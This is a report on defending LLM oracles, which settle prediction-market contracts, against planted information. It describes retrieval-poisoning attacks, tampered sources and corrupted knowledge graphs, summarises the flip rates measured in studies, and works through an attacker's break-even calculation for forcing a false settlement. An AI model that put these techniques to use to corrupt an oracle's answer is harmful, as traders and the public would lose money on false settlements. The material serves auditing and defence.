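# Defending LLM oracles against planted information: what attacks and defences cost

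## What an LLM oracle is and how false information reaches it

An LLM oracle is a large language model (LLM) whose answer to a factual or forecasting question triggers a payment or a decision. The word "oracle" comes from blockchain engineering, where it means any process that gives a program a fact from outside the chain, such as a share price, a flight delay or the winner of an election. Prediction markets offer the clearest examples, but an insurer that pays claims based on a model's assessment of the weather also uses an oracle, as does a ministry that acts on a model's forecast. The model usually looks up information before it answers, and strangers can write much of what it finds. Someone who profits from a wrong answer can therefore try to cause one by publishing false information.

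Smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold money and pay it out automatically, need oracles because they cannot look up outside facts. Every computer in the network must repeat the program's calculation and reach the same result, but the same web request can return different results a minute apart. Somebody therefore has to supply the fact, and everyone with money in the contract has to trust them. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, describes this "oracle problem" and the usual ways round it. Automated feeds are quick and cheap but suit structured data such as asset prices. People can handle awkwardly worded questions, but they are slower and cost more. A language model falls somewhere between, since it can read a rule in ordinary English and compare it with evidence. Kota cites losses of more than $400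 million from 41 oracle manipulation attacks on decentralised-finance services in 2022.

### One contract, from question to payout

A prediction market might offer a contract that pays $1 if it rained in Los Angeles on April 8, 2026, and nothing otherwise. The question is an example from Gensyn's *Create a Market*, part of the documentation for a platform where language models settle markets. While trading is open, the contract's price works roughly as a probability. At 30 cents, anyone who thinks the chance of rain is above 30% has a reason to buy. After that day, someone has to decide whether the contract pays out.

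The market's rules name the source that settles the question, in this case the website Weather Underground. The oracle, or a person working for it, fetches the relevant page and gives the model the text along with the question and the rules. In Gensyn's example, the evidence is one line reporting 0.02 inches of precipitation. The model compares that line with the rules and answers yes.

The next steps depend on the platform. Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, settles most questions through UMA, a protocol that runs an "optimistic" oracle, which accepts a proposed answer as correct unless somebody objects. Under Polymarket's rules, a proposer posts a bond, typically $750, behind an answer. Anyone then has two hours to dispute it by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A dispute opens a second round of proposing,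 and a dispute in that round sends the question to a vote by holders of UMA's token. A question that goes to a vote takes four to six days to resolve. Once a question is settled, holders of the winning side's tokens can exchange each one for $1.

UMA has restricted who can propose, although Polymarket's documentation describes proposing as open to anyone. *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) introduced a whitelist of proposers and left disputing open to all. The list began with 37 addresses, and UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* later extended eligibility to people with at least five proposals and 95% accuracy. An attacker who cannot get onto the list has to mislead someone who is on it, which makes planted information more useful, if anything. The bond and the two-hour window can also vary, since newer contracts described in OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* let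 an authorised party choose both within a registered range.

This design treats a lack of objections as agreement. UMA reports that 99.8% of requests settle without a vote, while Kota puts the share of disputed proposals at about 1.5%. These figures aren't directly comparable because a dispute does not always lead to a vote. On Polymarket, a first dispute leads to a new proposal instead. Neither figure measures how often anyone checked an answer, since an answer that nobody checked can go two hours without an objection just as a verified one can.

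### Who runs or has tested LLM oracles

Gensyn's platform Delphi, which opened in April 2026, is the clearest example of a model whose answer determines who gets paid. According to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026), the person who creates a market chooses the model in advance, and the platform fixes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that nobody can change them later. Creators can pick a hosted commercial model that searches the web itself. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce such a settlement exactly and have to trust that the model and the creator handled it properly. Creators can instead pick a model that anyone can re-run to get an identical answer, but then they have to gather the evidence by hand.

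UMA has tried a more cautious arrangement. Its Optimistic Truth Bot, started in March 2025, watches Polymarket questions and posts recommended answers on X. According to UMA (2025), the bot sends questions about prices and sports scores to small programs that query data services directly, and open-ended questions to Perplexity, an AI search service. A supervising component then rejects an answer if Polymarket's price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite answer. This check uses what traders know, but an attacker might also be able to move the price in a thinly traded market. In July 2025 the bot was still shadowing human proposers and had no money at risk.

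Other projects are at earlier stages or use LLMs for related work. GenLayer sells an LLM oracle and advertises settlement in under an hour for less than a dollar per market. Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, has built an agent on Anthropic's Claude, but The Paypers' *Kalshi develops AI agent to test prediction market contracts* describes it as a tool for testing the wording of contracts. According to Kota, an internal team settles Kalshi's markets, with a review committee for ambiguous cases.

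Most of the accuracy figures come from vendors. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* reports that a system using OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the outcome on 89.3% of 1,660 Polymarket questions, with 99.7% in sports, 85.0% in cryptocurrency and 84.3% in politics. UMA (2025) claimed "upwards of 90%" for its bot. Kota, a university researcher who does not sell an oracle, got 82.4% from the best single model on 1,189 Kalshi questions. These figures can't be used to rank the systems because the question sets differ, and newer models have overtaken all the ones tested. More importantly for this report, the figures are averages over ordinary questions. An oracle that is right 90% of the time without interference could still be wrong on nearly every question that somebody has paid to corrupt.

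### Resolution and forecasting

Settling the rain contract is a matter of resolution, which means deciding whether a past event happened under the contract's written rules. Predicting whether it will rain next April 8 is forecasting. Kota treats these as separate skills. A good forecaster is well calibrated, so when it gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Resolution is closer to fact-checking, because the resolver has to find evidence and apply a rule.

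For an attacker, the difference between a resolver and a forecaster is mainly timing. A model that resolves the question after April 8 can check the weather record, and a planted article that contradicts the record has to outweigh it. A model that forecasts beforehand has no such record. If a false report describes a development that would make the event more likely, there may be no authoritative source to check it against until after the model has issued its decision. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) and *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) both tested attacks on forecasters, so their results probably overstate the danger to a resolver with a sound official source, though it is hard to say by how much.

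Resolution loses this advantage when the official word is in dispute or late. The political economist Andrew Hall gives an example of each in *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, an essay on the site of the investment firm a16z crypto. More than $6 million had traded on the 2024 Venezuelan presidential election when the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner and the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, so "official information" and "credible reporting" conflicted. In another market, on the end of a US government shutdown, the rules relied on a federal agency's website. The president signed the funding bill on November 12, but the agency didn't update its site until November 13, and traders who had picked the 12th lost. A model resolving either question would have faced some of the same uncertainty as a forecaster. UMA's bot can answer "Too Early", but this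 helps only if the model detects that the evidence is not yet available.

### What retrieval puts in front of the model

Retrieval is the search step that supplies outside documents to the model before it answers. The model's training doesn't cover later news, so a separate program runs the search and pastes the results into the prompt, the text the model works from. Lu and Zhang describe a typical forecasting pipeline, in which the model writes several search queries from the question and a search program returns the best-matching articles published before the forecast date. The model rates each article for relevance, keeps the best and summarises them. It then produces several forecasts, and the system reports the median.

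An oracle may end up with very little evidence. The simplest forecasters that Zhang and Stadie tested read five passages of about 220 words each, or some 1,100 words in total. Kota's resolver received up to ten sources from one search. Larger systems read much more. Zhang and Stadie also tested a rebuilt version of the AIA Forecaster, which its vendor runs in production. In their version, ten agents each make up to six searches and read five passages per search, for a total of up to 300 passages before duplicates are removed. Broad searching should dilute a single false article, but it also gives the system more chances to retrieve it. Systems of this kind retrieved the planted article in about 90% of runs.

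None of these steps checks whether an article is true. Search ranking and relevance ratings both measure how well a text fits the question, and an article written with the question in mind fits it very well. Lu and Zhang found that their planted articles scored higher for relevance than genuine news.

### Routes for false information

Publishing on the open web requires the least access. Zhang and Stadie's attacker knows only the question, not the model or its searches, and can only write an article and wait for an index to collect it. This is realistic because commercial news-search services carry paid press-release wires, syndicated feeds and obscure outlets alongside the major publishers. Lu and Zhang also list content farms, attacker-owned sites and platforms where any user can post. False text can also appear without an attacker. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket’s AI Is Feeding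 Users Fabricated Information* found AI-written timelines on Polymarket that cited nonexistent Associated Press stories, including one about a presidential run that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez never announced. Another model searching the web could plausibly take such an entry as evidence.

Tampering with a source named in the contract is harder, since the attacker must reach that particular source, but the oracle may then check no others. Someone allegedly edited an online map of the war in Ukraine for this purpose. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* describes a Paris temperature market in April 2026 that depended on one airport sensor. The sensor's readings disagreed with those of every other weather service covering Paris, and a single trader made more than $21,000. The authorities then began investigating whether someone had physically interfered with the sensor, possibly with something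 like a hairdryer. A better language model would not help here, because it would still report the false measurement. The rain contract has the same weakness, since its 0.02 inches comes from a single website.

Most people can't tamper with private databases. UMA's bot takes prices from the exchange Binance and scores from the company SportsData IO, and an attacker would need a break-in or an insider to corrupt either source. Errors still get through. Gensyn recalls that in 2019 a faulty upstream feed led a Chainlink node to pass a wrong Korean won exchange rate to Synthetix, a trading protocol, and traders exploited it before anyone noticed. On Delphi, the insider may be the market's own creator, who copies the evidence into the prompt under the re-runnable option. Gaspar, in *Innovations in Prediction Markets*, written for the trading firm FalconX, notes that re-running the model proves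 only that the computation was correct, given the inputs. To catch a doctored input, someone has to check it against the source. Gensyn accepts the general point in *Building Delphi*, which calls trustworthiness "a property of the model plus what you feed it."

The remaining route is to bias the model itself by influencing its training data. In the a16z crypto essay, Hall considers this possible but slow, costly and uncertain. If the operator fixes the model before trading opens, the attacker has to act before the contract exists and guess which model the contract's creator will choose. Hall argues this without reporting an experiment, so the risk remains largely unmeasured.

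### False content and hidden instructions

Much of the existing security work on language models concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in a web page and the model follows it as if the user had typed it. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) distinguishes this from cases where the page contains false information but no command. In one example, two websites sell airline tickets to an automated shopping agent. One contains an instruction to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other offers to refund 90% of the price after three days. A filter can look for the command on the first site, but the refund offer is an ordinary commercial claim, and its wording wouldn't reveal that the seller was lying.

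Schlichtkrull calls the second kind an attack by content, and it is the main subject of what follows. The articles in Zhang and Stadie's experiments are an example. They read as news reports and contain no forecast of their own and no instructions to the model, so detectors of hidden commands have nothing to find. An operator can't solve the problem by making the model ignore new evidence, because the oracle would then be useless. It has to be persuaded by true reports but not by false ones, and telling them apart generally means finding other evidence. Schlichtkrull gave 19 models false or misleading documents in 60 invented scenarios, and without protection the models passed between 62% and 98% of the documents on to the user.

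### The attacker, the defender and the question between them

The attacker is anyone who gains if the oracle gives a false answer. The defender is whoever runs or audits the oracle, although much of the loss may fall on traders or the public. Eight quantities describe the contest between them. The examples assume that it rained in Los Angeles and that the attacker wants the contract to settle as "no".

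| Symbol | Meaning | In the rain contract |
|---|---|---|
| G | The attacker's payout if the false answer is accepted | $1 for every "no" token the attacker holds |
| c | Everything the attacker spends beforehand | The price of those tokens, plus the articles and websites |
| s | The chance of acceptance when nobody verifies | How often the planted material leads the model to answer "no" |
| q | The chance that the defender verifies an answer | How often someone opens the weather record independently |
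| d | The chance that verification catches an attack | How often that second look exposes the false answer |
| v | The cost of one verification | Staff time, or further model calls |
| F | The penalty on an attacker who is caught | A forfeited bond, frozen winnings or prosecution |
| L | The defender's loss from a false answer | Compensation to holders of "yes", and traders who leave |

Published experiments bear most directly on s. Zhang and Stadie found that one fabricated article reversed 74% to 82% of the forecasts that opposed it, once the model had seen it. But s also depends on whether the search returns the article at all. Even the operator usually can't tell what q and d are, for the reason that UMA's undisputed answers illustrate. G and L can differ, because a trader with a small position can ruin a market in which other people hold much more.

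Given these quantities, the practical question is which defences raise the attacker's cost by more than they cost the defender. A defence that stops an attack in the laboratory may still fail this test, because the defender pays for a filter or a second opinion on every question the defence covers, including the great majority that nobody would try to corrupt, while the attacker spends money only where G is large enough to justify it.

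## Measuring how far planted articles move an oracle

An operator can estimate s, the chance that a false answer goes through when nobody verifies it, by attacking a private copy of the oracle. The test adds planted articles to a stored collection of documents, so nothing false reaches the public web and no real market moves. Two studies, one by Lu and Zhang and the other by Zhang and Stadie, used this approach, and most of the procedure below comes from them. Zhang and Stadie paid only about $1,750 for model calls in a study of nearly 500 questions and eight forecasting systems.

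### The procedure

An auditor needs a fixed archive and a set of questions whose outcomes the auditor already knows. If the system makes forecasts, the archive must end when the system would have answered, or the model may find the outcome there. The dates printed on articles are unreliable for setting this limit. In Lu and Zhang's archive they ran from 1995 to 2029, so the researchers used the time a crawler collected each page and let the system search only the 60 days before each question's cut-off. The model may also have learned the outcome in training. To check for this, Zhang and Stadie asked each model about some 20 dated events from 2026 without letting it search, and every model answered "unknown" to all of them.

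The auditor next runs the untouched system twice on every question to measure the noise floor, which is how often its forecasts change when nothing has been planted. Language models generate text partly at random, so an auditor who runs the clean system only once will count some ordinary variation as successful attack. In Lu and Zhang's simplest system, forecasts from two clean runs differed by 0.06 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 12% of them changed sides. Zhang and Stadie's equivalent figure for stock forecasts was 17%.

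The third set of runs adds a placebo, a balanced article on the same topic. This is necessary because almost any extra reading raised the forecasts of Lu and Zhang's small models. Their average forecast rose from 0.20 with no documents to 0.46 with three to five, although only 15% of the questions ended in "yes". Five balanced articles alone moved 30% of the "no" forecasts to "yes" and 17% of the "yes" forecasts to "no".

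The auditor adds the planted articles only after this. They should match the placebo in number and length, and the auditor should decide which side the attacker wants on each question before running anything. Somebody also has to read the articles. Zhang and Stadie had a model draft 230 articles for one group of prediction-market questions and approved 188. They still found four mistakes after the runs, though removing those articles changed the overall rates by less than one percentage point.

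For each run, the auditor records three things:

- The retrieval rate is the share of runs in which the search puts a planted article in front of the model.
- The probability shift is (attacked forecast − clean forecast) × direction, where direction is +1 if the attacker wants "yes" and −1 if the attacker wants "no".
- The flip rate is the share of forecasts opposed to the attacker's aim that end up on the attacker's side of 0.5.

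In one question, Lu and Zhang asked their system whether Tether, a cryptocurrency company, would become insolvent in 2025. The system gave a probability of 0.15 without planted articles and 0.95 with five, a shift of +0.80 and a flip. A move from 0.15 to 0.45 would not count as a flip, but someone trading on the forecast could still profit from it. Subtracting the placebo's result from either measure gives the net effect of the false content.

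The flip rate leaves out forecasts that already agreed with the attacker, so it is always larger than the share of all forecasts that change. On Zhang and Stadie's prediction-market questions, a planted article flipped 74% of opposing forecasts but changed the side of 52% of forecasts overall. Leaving out the agreeing forecasts also shrinks the sample. With 100 opposing forecasts on separate questions, a measured flip rate of 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points. Running one question many times doesn't reduce that margin much, because all the runs share the same article and surrounding news.

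### Forced exposure and the system's own search

Since a system may have a weak search and a sceptical model, or the reverse, Zhang and Stadie ran two tests. For forced exposure, they placed the article at the top of the text that the model read. For the other test, they only added it to the archive and let the system search as usual. For a system that searches once, the results combine as follows:

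end-to-end flip rate = (retrieval rate × flip rate when retrieved) + (1 − retrieval rate) × noise floor

One of their single-search systems retrieved the planted article in 15% of runs on stock questions. Of the opposing forecasts, 76% flipped when the system retrieved the article and 20% flipped when it didn't. The formula gives 0.15 × 76% + 0.85 × 20%, or about 28%, and 17 of those 28 points are noise from runs that didn't retrieve the article. The model follows most of the false articles it reads, but the search rarely supplies them, so an operator who saw only the total might think that the model resists them fairly well.

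That kind of protection can disappear when the operator changes the search. Zhang and Stadie included 19 questions about whether a price would be above a certain level on a given date. The single-search system retrieved the planted article in 5% of runs, because the archive held many genuine price reports that ranked above it. Once the article was in the context, it flipped 88% of opposing forecasts.

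Forced exposure also has to use the same channel as the live system. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.1 would accept false data. The model accepted it in none of 30 trials when they pasted it into the prompt, but every time when the same data came back from a database query the model had made. Two other models nearly always accepted it either way. An auditor who tests by pasting articles into a chat window could therefore miss a vulnerability in the live system.

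### Small models and a large archive

Lu and Zhang's September 2026 study has the larger archive, with 17.4 million news articles from about 10,600 publishers. They added planted articles to it, then had three forecasters do their own searches of the archive to answer 500 resolved yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasters. All three forecasters used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

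With the simplest forecaster and an attacker who wanted "yes", one planted article per question flipped 56% of opposing forecasts, and ten flipped 89%. The archive's size gave little protection, since the search returned 84% of the planted articles. The average shift was +0.26 when a planted article ranked first in the results, but only +0.08 when the best-placed one ranked between seventh and twentieth. The attacker did not need to know which model would read the articles. Five articles written by one model flipped 76% of opposing forecasts from a forecaster built on a different model.

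The publisher's name had no visible effect, even though it was in the models' input. Lu and Zhang labelled the same articles as coming from major wire services, obscure websites and the outlets that appeared most often in the archive, and the average shifts were 0.215, 0.212 and 0.214 respectively. An operator who wants an article's source to count therefore has to enforce that outside the model, for example with an allow-list of publishers.

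Lu and Zhang also tested a more careful forecaster, which was more accurate than the simpler version without planted articles but moved further when they were added. They told it to respect base rates and treat single-source reports sceptically, and let it keep at most five documents, all of which it had to rate as highly relevant. Without planted articles, its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, fell from 0.250 to 0.184 (lower is better). But the net shift from five planted articles rose from 0.18 to 0.22. The stricter relevance test removed a larger share of the genuine news than of the planted news, so planted articles made up an average of 3.7 of the five documents it kept, compared with 4.1 of ten in the simpler version. The flip rate also rose, from 74% to 77%, but that difference is within the margin of error.

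All of these forecasters were weak to begin with. Answering 15% to every question would have given a Brier score of 0.127, better than any of them, and market prices scored 0.074. A model that overreacts to genuine news will probably overreact to false news too. On its own, the study doesn't show whether stronger models are harder to fool.

### Newer models and deployed systems

Zhang and Stadie mostly answered that question in a November 2026 study. They tested five models from five companies (GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.20 and GLM-5.3 Flash) on 183 stock questions, and four of them on 308 questions about sports, politics and economic releases. With the article in context, the overall flip rate was 82% on stocks (75% to 97% across models) and 74% on the other questions (73% to 77%). These newer models were no more resistant than Lu and Zhang's small ones, although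 the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable.

They also tested their rebuilds of two production systems. The AIA Forecaster averages its agents' forecasts and has a supervisor that reads their work, while xAI's Grok forecasting system averages eight independent runs. Each cell in the table gives, in order, the flip rate under forced exposure, the share of runs in which the system's own search found the article, and the flip rate under that search.

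| Questions | Single search | AIA Forecaster | Grok system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 80% / 17% / 33% | 54% / 88% / 33% | 93% / 90% / 41% |
| Sports | 51% / 23% / 16% | 31% / 88% / 22% | 33% / 85% / 26% |
| Politics | 88% / 33% / 31% | 63% / 98% / 63% | 77% / 97% / 74% |
| Economic releases | 83% / 28% / 30% | 62% / 89% / 46% | 69% / 83% / 57% |

On stocks, the single search and the AIA Forecaster both have a final flip rate of 33%. The single search seldom found the article, and most of its flips are noise. The AIA Forecaster found the article in 88% of runs, so most of its flips come from the article.

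On the stock questions, the Grok system found the article in 90% of runs and followed it 93% of the time under forced exposure, yet only 41% of its opposing forecasts flipped under its own search. This is probably because forced exposure gave the article to all eight runs, whereas the system counts as having found it if a single run did, so the average still includes forecasts made without it. An auditor of a multi-agent oracle should therefore record how many agents read the article, not only whether any did.

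Averaging gave less protection than the AIA figures suggest. When Zhang and Stadie ran Grok 4.20 inside the AIA Forecaster, its flip rate on stocks under forced exposure rose from 54% to 96%. The earlier gain depended on the model weighing the planted article against the 20 or so other passages each agent had read, which Grok 4.20 hardly did.

The 90% retrieval figure may not hold on the open web. Zhang and Stadie used archives of only 3,000 to 4,500 passages each and did not reproduce the vendors' own search engines. Lu and Zhang found an 84% retrieval rate in a far larger archive, which suggests that size alone won't keep a planted article from being retrieved. But the same general kind of search that Lu and Zhang used retrieved the article in just 2% of Zhang and Stadie's stock runs when the system made one query and kept five passages. Retrieval rates vary so much with these details that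 an operator can't assume a published rate applies to their own system.

### Why models follow a false article

Zhang and Stadie tested whether any new document in first place would change the forecasts by putting a genuine article there instead, one from the same period that the system had not retrieved. The genuine article changed 22% of stock decisions and 17% of forecasts on the other questions, compared with 64% and 52% for the fabricated one. On stocks, it moved the typical forecast by 0.2 percentage points, while the fabricated article moved it by 1.0. They conclude that adding a document explains about a third of the effect and the invented claim explains the rest.

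The genuine articles in this control were probably less relevant than the fabrications, because nobody wrote them to answer the question and the search had passed over them. So although the comparison rules out position as the main cause, it doesn't show that a false report moves a model further than an equally relevant true one. An oracle should move a long way in response to a true report that a company has just received an enormous fine, but the model can't tell whether the fine is real.

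Zhang and Stadie showed four models one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fabricated articles, but also 46% of the genuine ones. At those rates, if one retrieved passage in 100 is planted, only about 2% of the flagged passages will be planted. The models had no knowledge of events after their training, so real and invented news were equally unfamiliar. They could still partly tell them apart, because when told that exactly one of five passages was false, they chose the right one 94% of the time, though an oracle in use never has that information. *The Illusion of Choice*, a study of manipulated decision-support systems, similarly found that AI agents had a false-alarm rate of 48% when judging whether someone had manipulated the evidence, compared with 30% for people.

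The same models rarely raised any doubt when asked for a forecast. Zhang and Stadie had another model read the explanations that accompanied the attacked forecasts. In the single-search system, 95% of the explanations gave the invented event as a reason for the forecast, and 6% questioned whether it had happened. The AIA supervisor raised doubts more often, flagging in 29% of attacked runs that the event rested on one wire report or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor replaces the agents' average only when its confidence is high. Under the system's own search, it replaced the average in 15 of 180 runs, and in 11 of those it moved the forecast towards the planted article.

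### Two articles that contradict each other

Some attackers might want an answer too uncertain to use, for instance to delay a payout or force a dispute. Zhang and Stadie tried to produce one by planting two articles that pointed in opposite directions, but it didn't work. They counted a stock forecast as "no call" when the predicted move was too small to act on. Without planted articles, 68% of forecasts were "no call". The share fell to 30% with one planted article and 31% with two contradictory ones.

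The attacker did lose control of the direction. Forecasts followed the attacker's preferred article 86% of the time when the opposing article was absent, but only 44% when it was present. In one Texas Instruments example, the clean forecast was a rise of 0.6% over five days. With a false supply deal listed above a false lawsuit, the model predicted a rise of 4.0%, and with the order reversed, a fall of 6.5%. In 83% of cases the explanation mentioned the conflict between the articles, but none of the 614 explanations that the researchers examined hedged on the direction. An operator who plans to escalate uncertain answers to a person therefore can't rely on the model's forecast to show the uncertainty.

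### How the effect grows with the number of articles

The two studies disagree about the effect of adding more articles. Both sets of results in the table come from the system's own search. Lu and Zhang's column shows results for their simplest forecaster when the attacker wanted it to answer "yes". Zhang and Stadie's columns show results for a single-search system when the planted articles were reworded copies of one article about a stock.

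| Planted articles | Lu and Zhang, flip rate | Zhang and Stadie, retrieval rate | Zhang and Stadie, flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 21% | 28% |
| 2 | not tested | 28% | 37% |
| 3 | 70% | not tested | not tested |
| 4 | not tested | 27% | 29% |
| 5 | 74% | not tested | not tested |
| 8 | not tested | 28% | 29% |
| 10 | 89% | not tested | not tested |

Lu and Zhang's curve rises steeply at first and then more slowly, while Zhang and Stadie's is flat within sampling error. The difference may arise because Lu and Zhang's articles approached each question from several editorial angles, whereas reworded copies tend to match the same searches and compete with one another. When Zhang and Stadie planted four articles that covered the same invented event in different ways, the retrieval rate rose from 25% to 59%. The flip rate rose from 26% to 42%, but with only 44 questions that increase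 could be due to chance.

The shift also depends on what share of the documents the forecaster keeps are planted. In Lu and Zhang's data, the average shift reached +0.39 when that share was at least three quarters. A test with a single article therefore gives a lower estimate of s than a determined attacker could reach, and a test with eight near-identical copies may not give a better one. How many articles an attacker would pay for depends on G and c as well as on how the shift changes with the planted share.

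### Harm that average accuracy hides

An operator who watches only an oracle's average accuracy could miss an attack. Zhang and Stadie found that it barely changed when the oracle was attacked. On the stock questions, the clean forecasts got the direction right 48% of the time and the attacked forecasts 52%, a difference well within the noise.

Accuracy fell from 50% to 15% on questions where the attacker argued for the wrong outcome, and rose from 46% to 86% where the attacker argued for the right one. The forecasts mostly followed the attacker's guesses about the future, which were correct about half the time, so the losses and gains cancelled. In Lu and Zhang's data, planting five articles that argued for "no" even improved the simplest forecaster's Brier score, from 0.250 to 0.217, because most of the questions ended in "no".

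This cancellation shouldn't occur when an oracle resolves past events, since an attacker then profits only from a false answer. Average accuracy can still hide the damage if attacks are rare. Suppose an oracle settles 1,000 contracts at 90% accuracy and an attacker flips seven answers that would have been right. Accuracy falls to 89.3%, a drop that is easy to miss even if those seven contracts held most of the money. It makes more sense to weight errors by the amount at stake and to compare attacked and clean runs on the same questions.

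### Better falsehoods, true facts and corrupted databases

The planted articles in both forecasting studies were fairly ordinary. Zhang and Stadie did not tune theirs against any defence, and Lu and Zhang's small writing model sometimes got its dates wrong. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of more polished evidence. They built MisBelief, a set of 4,800 false claims with supporting evidence that other models had revised until it looked credible, and asked seven models to rate each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The refined evidence raised ratings by 93% on average across the models. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating fell from 1.94 with no evidence to 1.72 with first-draft evidence, then rose to 3.91 after three rounds of revision.

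A single refined piece raised GPT-5's ratings by 85%. Qwen-turbo, the only model that Wan and colleagues tested with reasoning both on and off, did worse with it on, rating the subtlest claims at 4.05 rather than 3.36. These results probably overstate the danger to an oracle, because the models saw only evidence that supported the false claim, and a working search would usually return some genuine reporting as well.

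An attacker can mislead a model using only true statements. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) arranged true social media posts about six real news events to suggest a rumour that was false or unconfirmed, a method they call Generative Montage. Across fourteen models, the commercial ones adopted the intended conclusion 74% of the time on average and the open ones 71%. No clean run was subtracted from these rates, and most of the models are old. Among the commercial models, Claude 3 Haiku was misled 92% of the time and the newer Claude 4.5 Haiku 42%. In a test on one event with one model, the effect peaked at 11 to 15 posts and then weakened as extra posts introduced contradictions.

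Checking each post separately would have found nothing wrong. When Hu and colleagues passed the misled models' analyses to a majority vote or an AI judge, the final decision was still wrong more than 60% of the time. Contracts with precise rules should be less exposed to selected true posts than contracts that depend on motive or cause, since such posts can suggest that one event led to another but can't easily suggest a rainfall figure. Lu and Zhang's results weakly support this. Their attack flipped 58% of forecasts on Metaculus questions, which tend to have detailed criteria, and 74% on Polymarket questions, but there were only 57 Metaculus questions, and those were also about events further in the future.

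Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker can write to a private database. They used a knowledge graph, which stores things and the links between them, with 42 million entries describing a large body of software. They added three false entries implying that a piece of code screened its inputs for attacks. Nine models queried the data and were asked whether the code was safe from one type of attack. The models accepted the false entries in all 269 valid trials, although one model's acceptance rate falls to 80% under a stricter scoring that doesn't count hedged answers.

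Three models accepted the false data in every trial when asked a yes-or-no question, but in only 3%, 7% and 55% of trials when asked for a general analysis. Oracles that settle contracts use yes-or-no questions, so the 100% rate is the relevant one. The quality of the planted entries also mattered. Entries with suspicious names fooled none of the three models tested, entries with one or two giveaways fooled them in 15% to 32% of trials, and competent entries always succeeded. If an auditor plants only clumsy entries, a good result is therefore very weak evidence that the oracle is safe.

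### What changes when the oracle resolves a past event

None of these experiments tested planted articles on a model applying a contract's rules to a finished event. The forecasting studies deliberately removed the outcome from the archive and did not let the planted articles state it. Someone attacking a resolver has to claim outright that something happened when it did not. The flip rates from those studies therefore can't be used as estimates of s for a resolver, except perhaps when the official record is late or in dispute.

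In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tested conditions closer to those of an oracle resolving a question, because they left the correct document in the collection. They planted one misleading document at a time among biomedical papers, financial reports or accounts of recent events, and asked a factual question that the correct document answered. On recent events, the search always placed the planted document in the top five, and the model, GPT-4o mini, gave the false answer 75% of the time. The attacker didn't know how the question would be worded, whereas someone attacking an oracle would, because the contract is public. However, GPT-4o mini is an old model, and newer ones may weigh conflicting documents better.

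In their biomedical results, reading more documents also did not reduce the attack's overall success. When the system read the top five documents, it retrieved the planted one in 76% of trials and gave the false answer in 78% of those. When it read the top 20, the false-answer rate fell to 63%, apparently because more genuine evidence was present, but the retrieval rate rose to 95%. Multiplying the two rates gives the attack's success rate across all trials, which was 59% with five documents and 60% with 20.

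Other findings probably carry over to resolvers. The models' insensitivity to publishers' names doesn't depend on the question being about the future, and a resolver's model also lacks information about events after its training. A resolver has a better chance of finding independent reports, however, because genuine coverage accumulates once an event is over. Zhang and Stadie's results on price questions suggest how much this could help: real reports were so abundant that they kept the planted article out of 95% of runs.

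An auditor of a resolver can use the same procedure but needs an archive that runs past the event and includes the source named in the contract. A second version without that source would imitate a late update, as in the government shutdown market, and a third with conflicting official claims would imitate the Venezuelan election. The scoring must also change, because a resolver may answer only "yes", "no" or "Too Early", which leaves no probability shift to measure. An attack that turns a correct "yes" into "Too Early" delays the payout without redirecting it. The auditor should count those cases separately, because s covers only the false answers that would pay the attacker.

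## Calculating when an attack pays

An attacker spends c in advance and receives G with probability s. If nobody verifies the answer, the average profit is

expected profit = sG − c

and the attack breaks even when s = c/G. This is the standard calculation for any bet. It assumes that the attacker cares only about the average result, and it leaves out verification and penalties, so it describes the attacker's best case.

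Suppose it did rain in Los Angeles, and the "no" tokens in the rain contract have fallen to $0.03. An attacker buys 100,000 of them for $3,000 and plants one article, at an assumed cost of $1,000. If the contract settles as "no", each token pays $1, so G = $100,000, c = $4,000 and the break-even s is 4%. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade, in which an attacker buys the losing tokens for almost nothing once the true outcome is clear, then forces a false settlement. People do trade such tokens. Slashdot's *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026), a summary of a Wired investigation, indicates how much trading continues after an event is over.

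The 4% has two parts. The tokens account for three percentage points, because each costs 3% of what it might pay, and the article accounts for one. In general,

break-even s = average token price + (cost of articles ÷ number of tokens)

With only 5,000 tokens, the same article adds 20 points to the break-even s instead of one, raising it to 23%. The fixed cost of planting an article therefore gives a small market some protection, however easily the article sways the model. The break-even s also depends on when the attacker buys. Someone who buys at $0.30 before the day of the forecast needs s above 30% even if the articles are free.

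If the oracle wrongly settles more than 3% of contracts like this one without being attacked, the losing tokens are already worth buying at $0.03. The cost of the article should therefore be compared only with the extra profit from increasing s, the chance of a false settlement. In the example, the article pays for itself if it raises s by more than one percentage point.

### What reduces the gain

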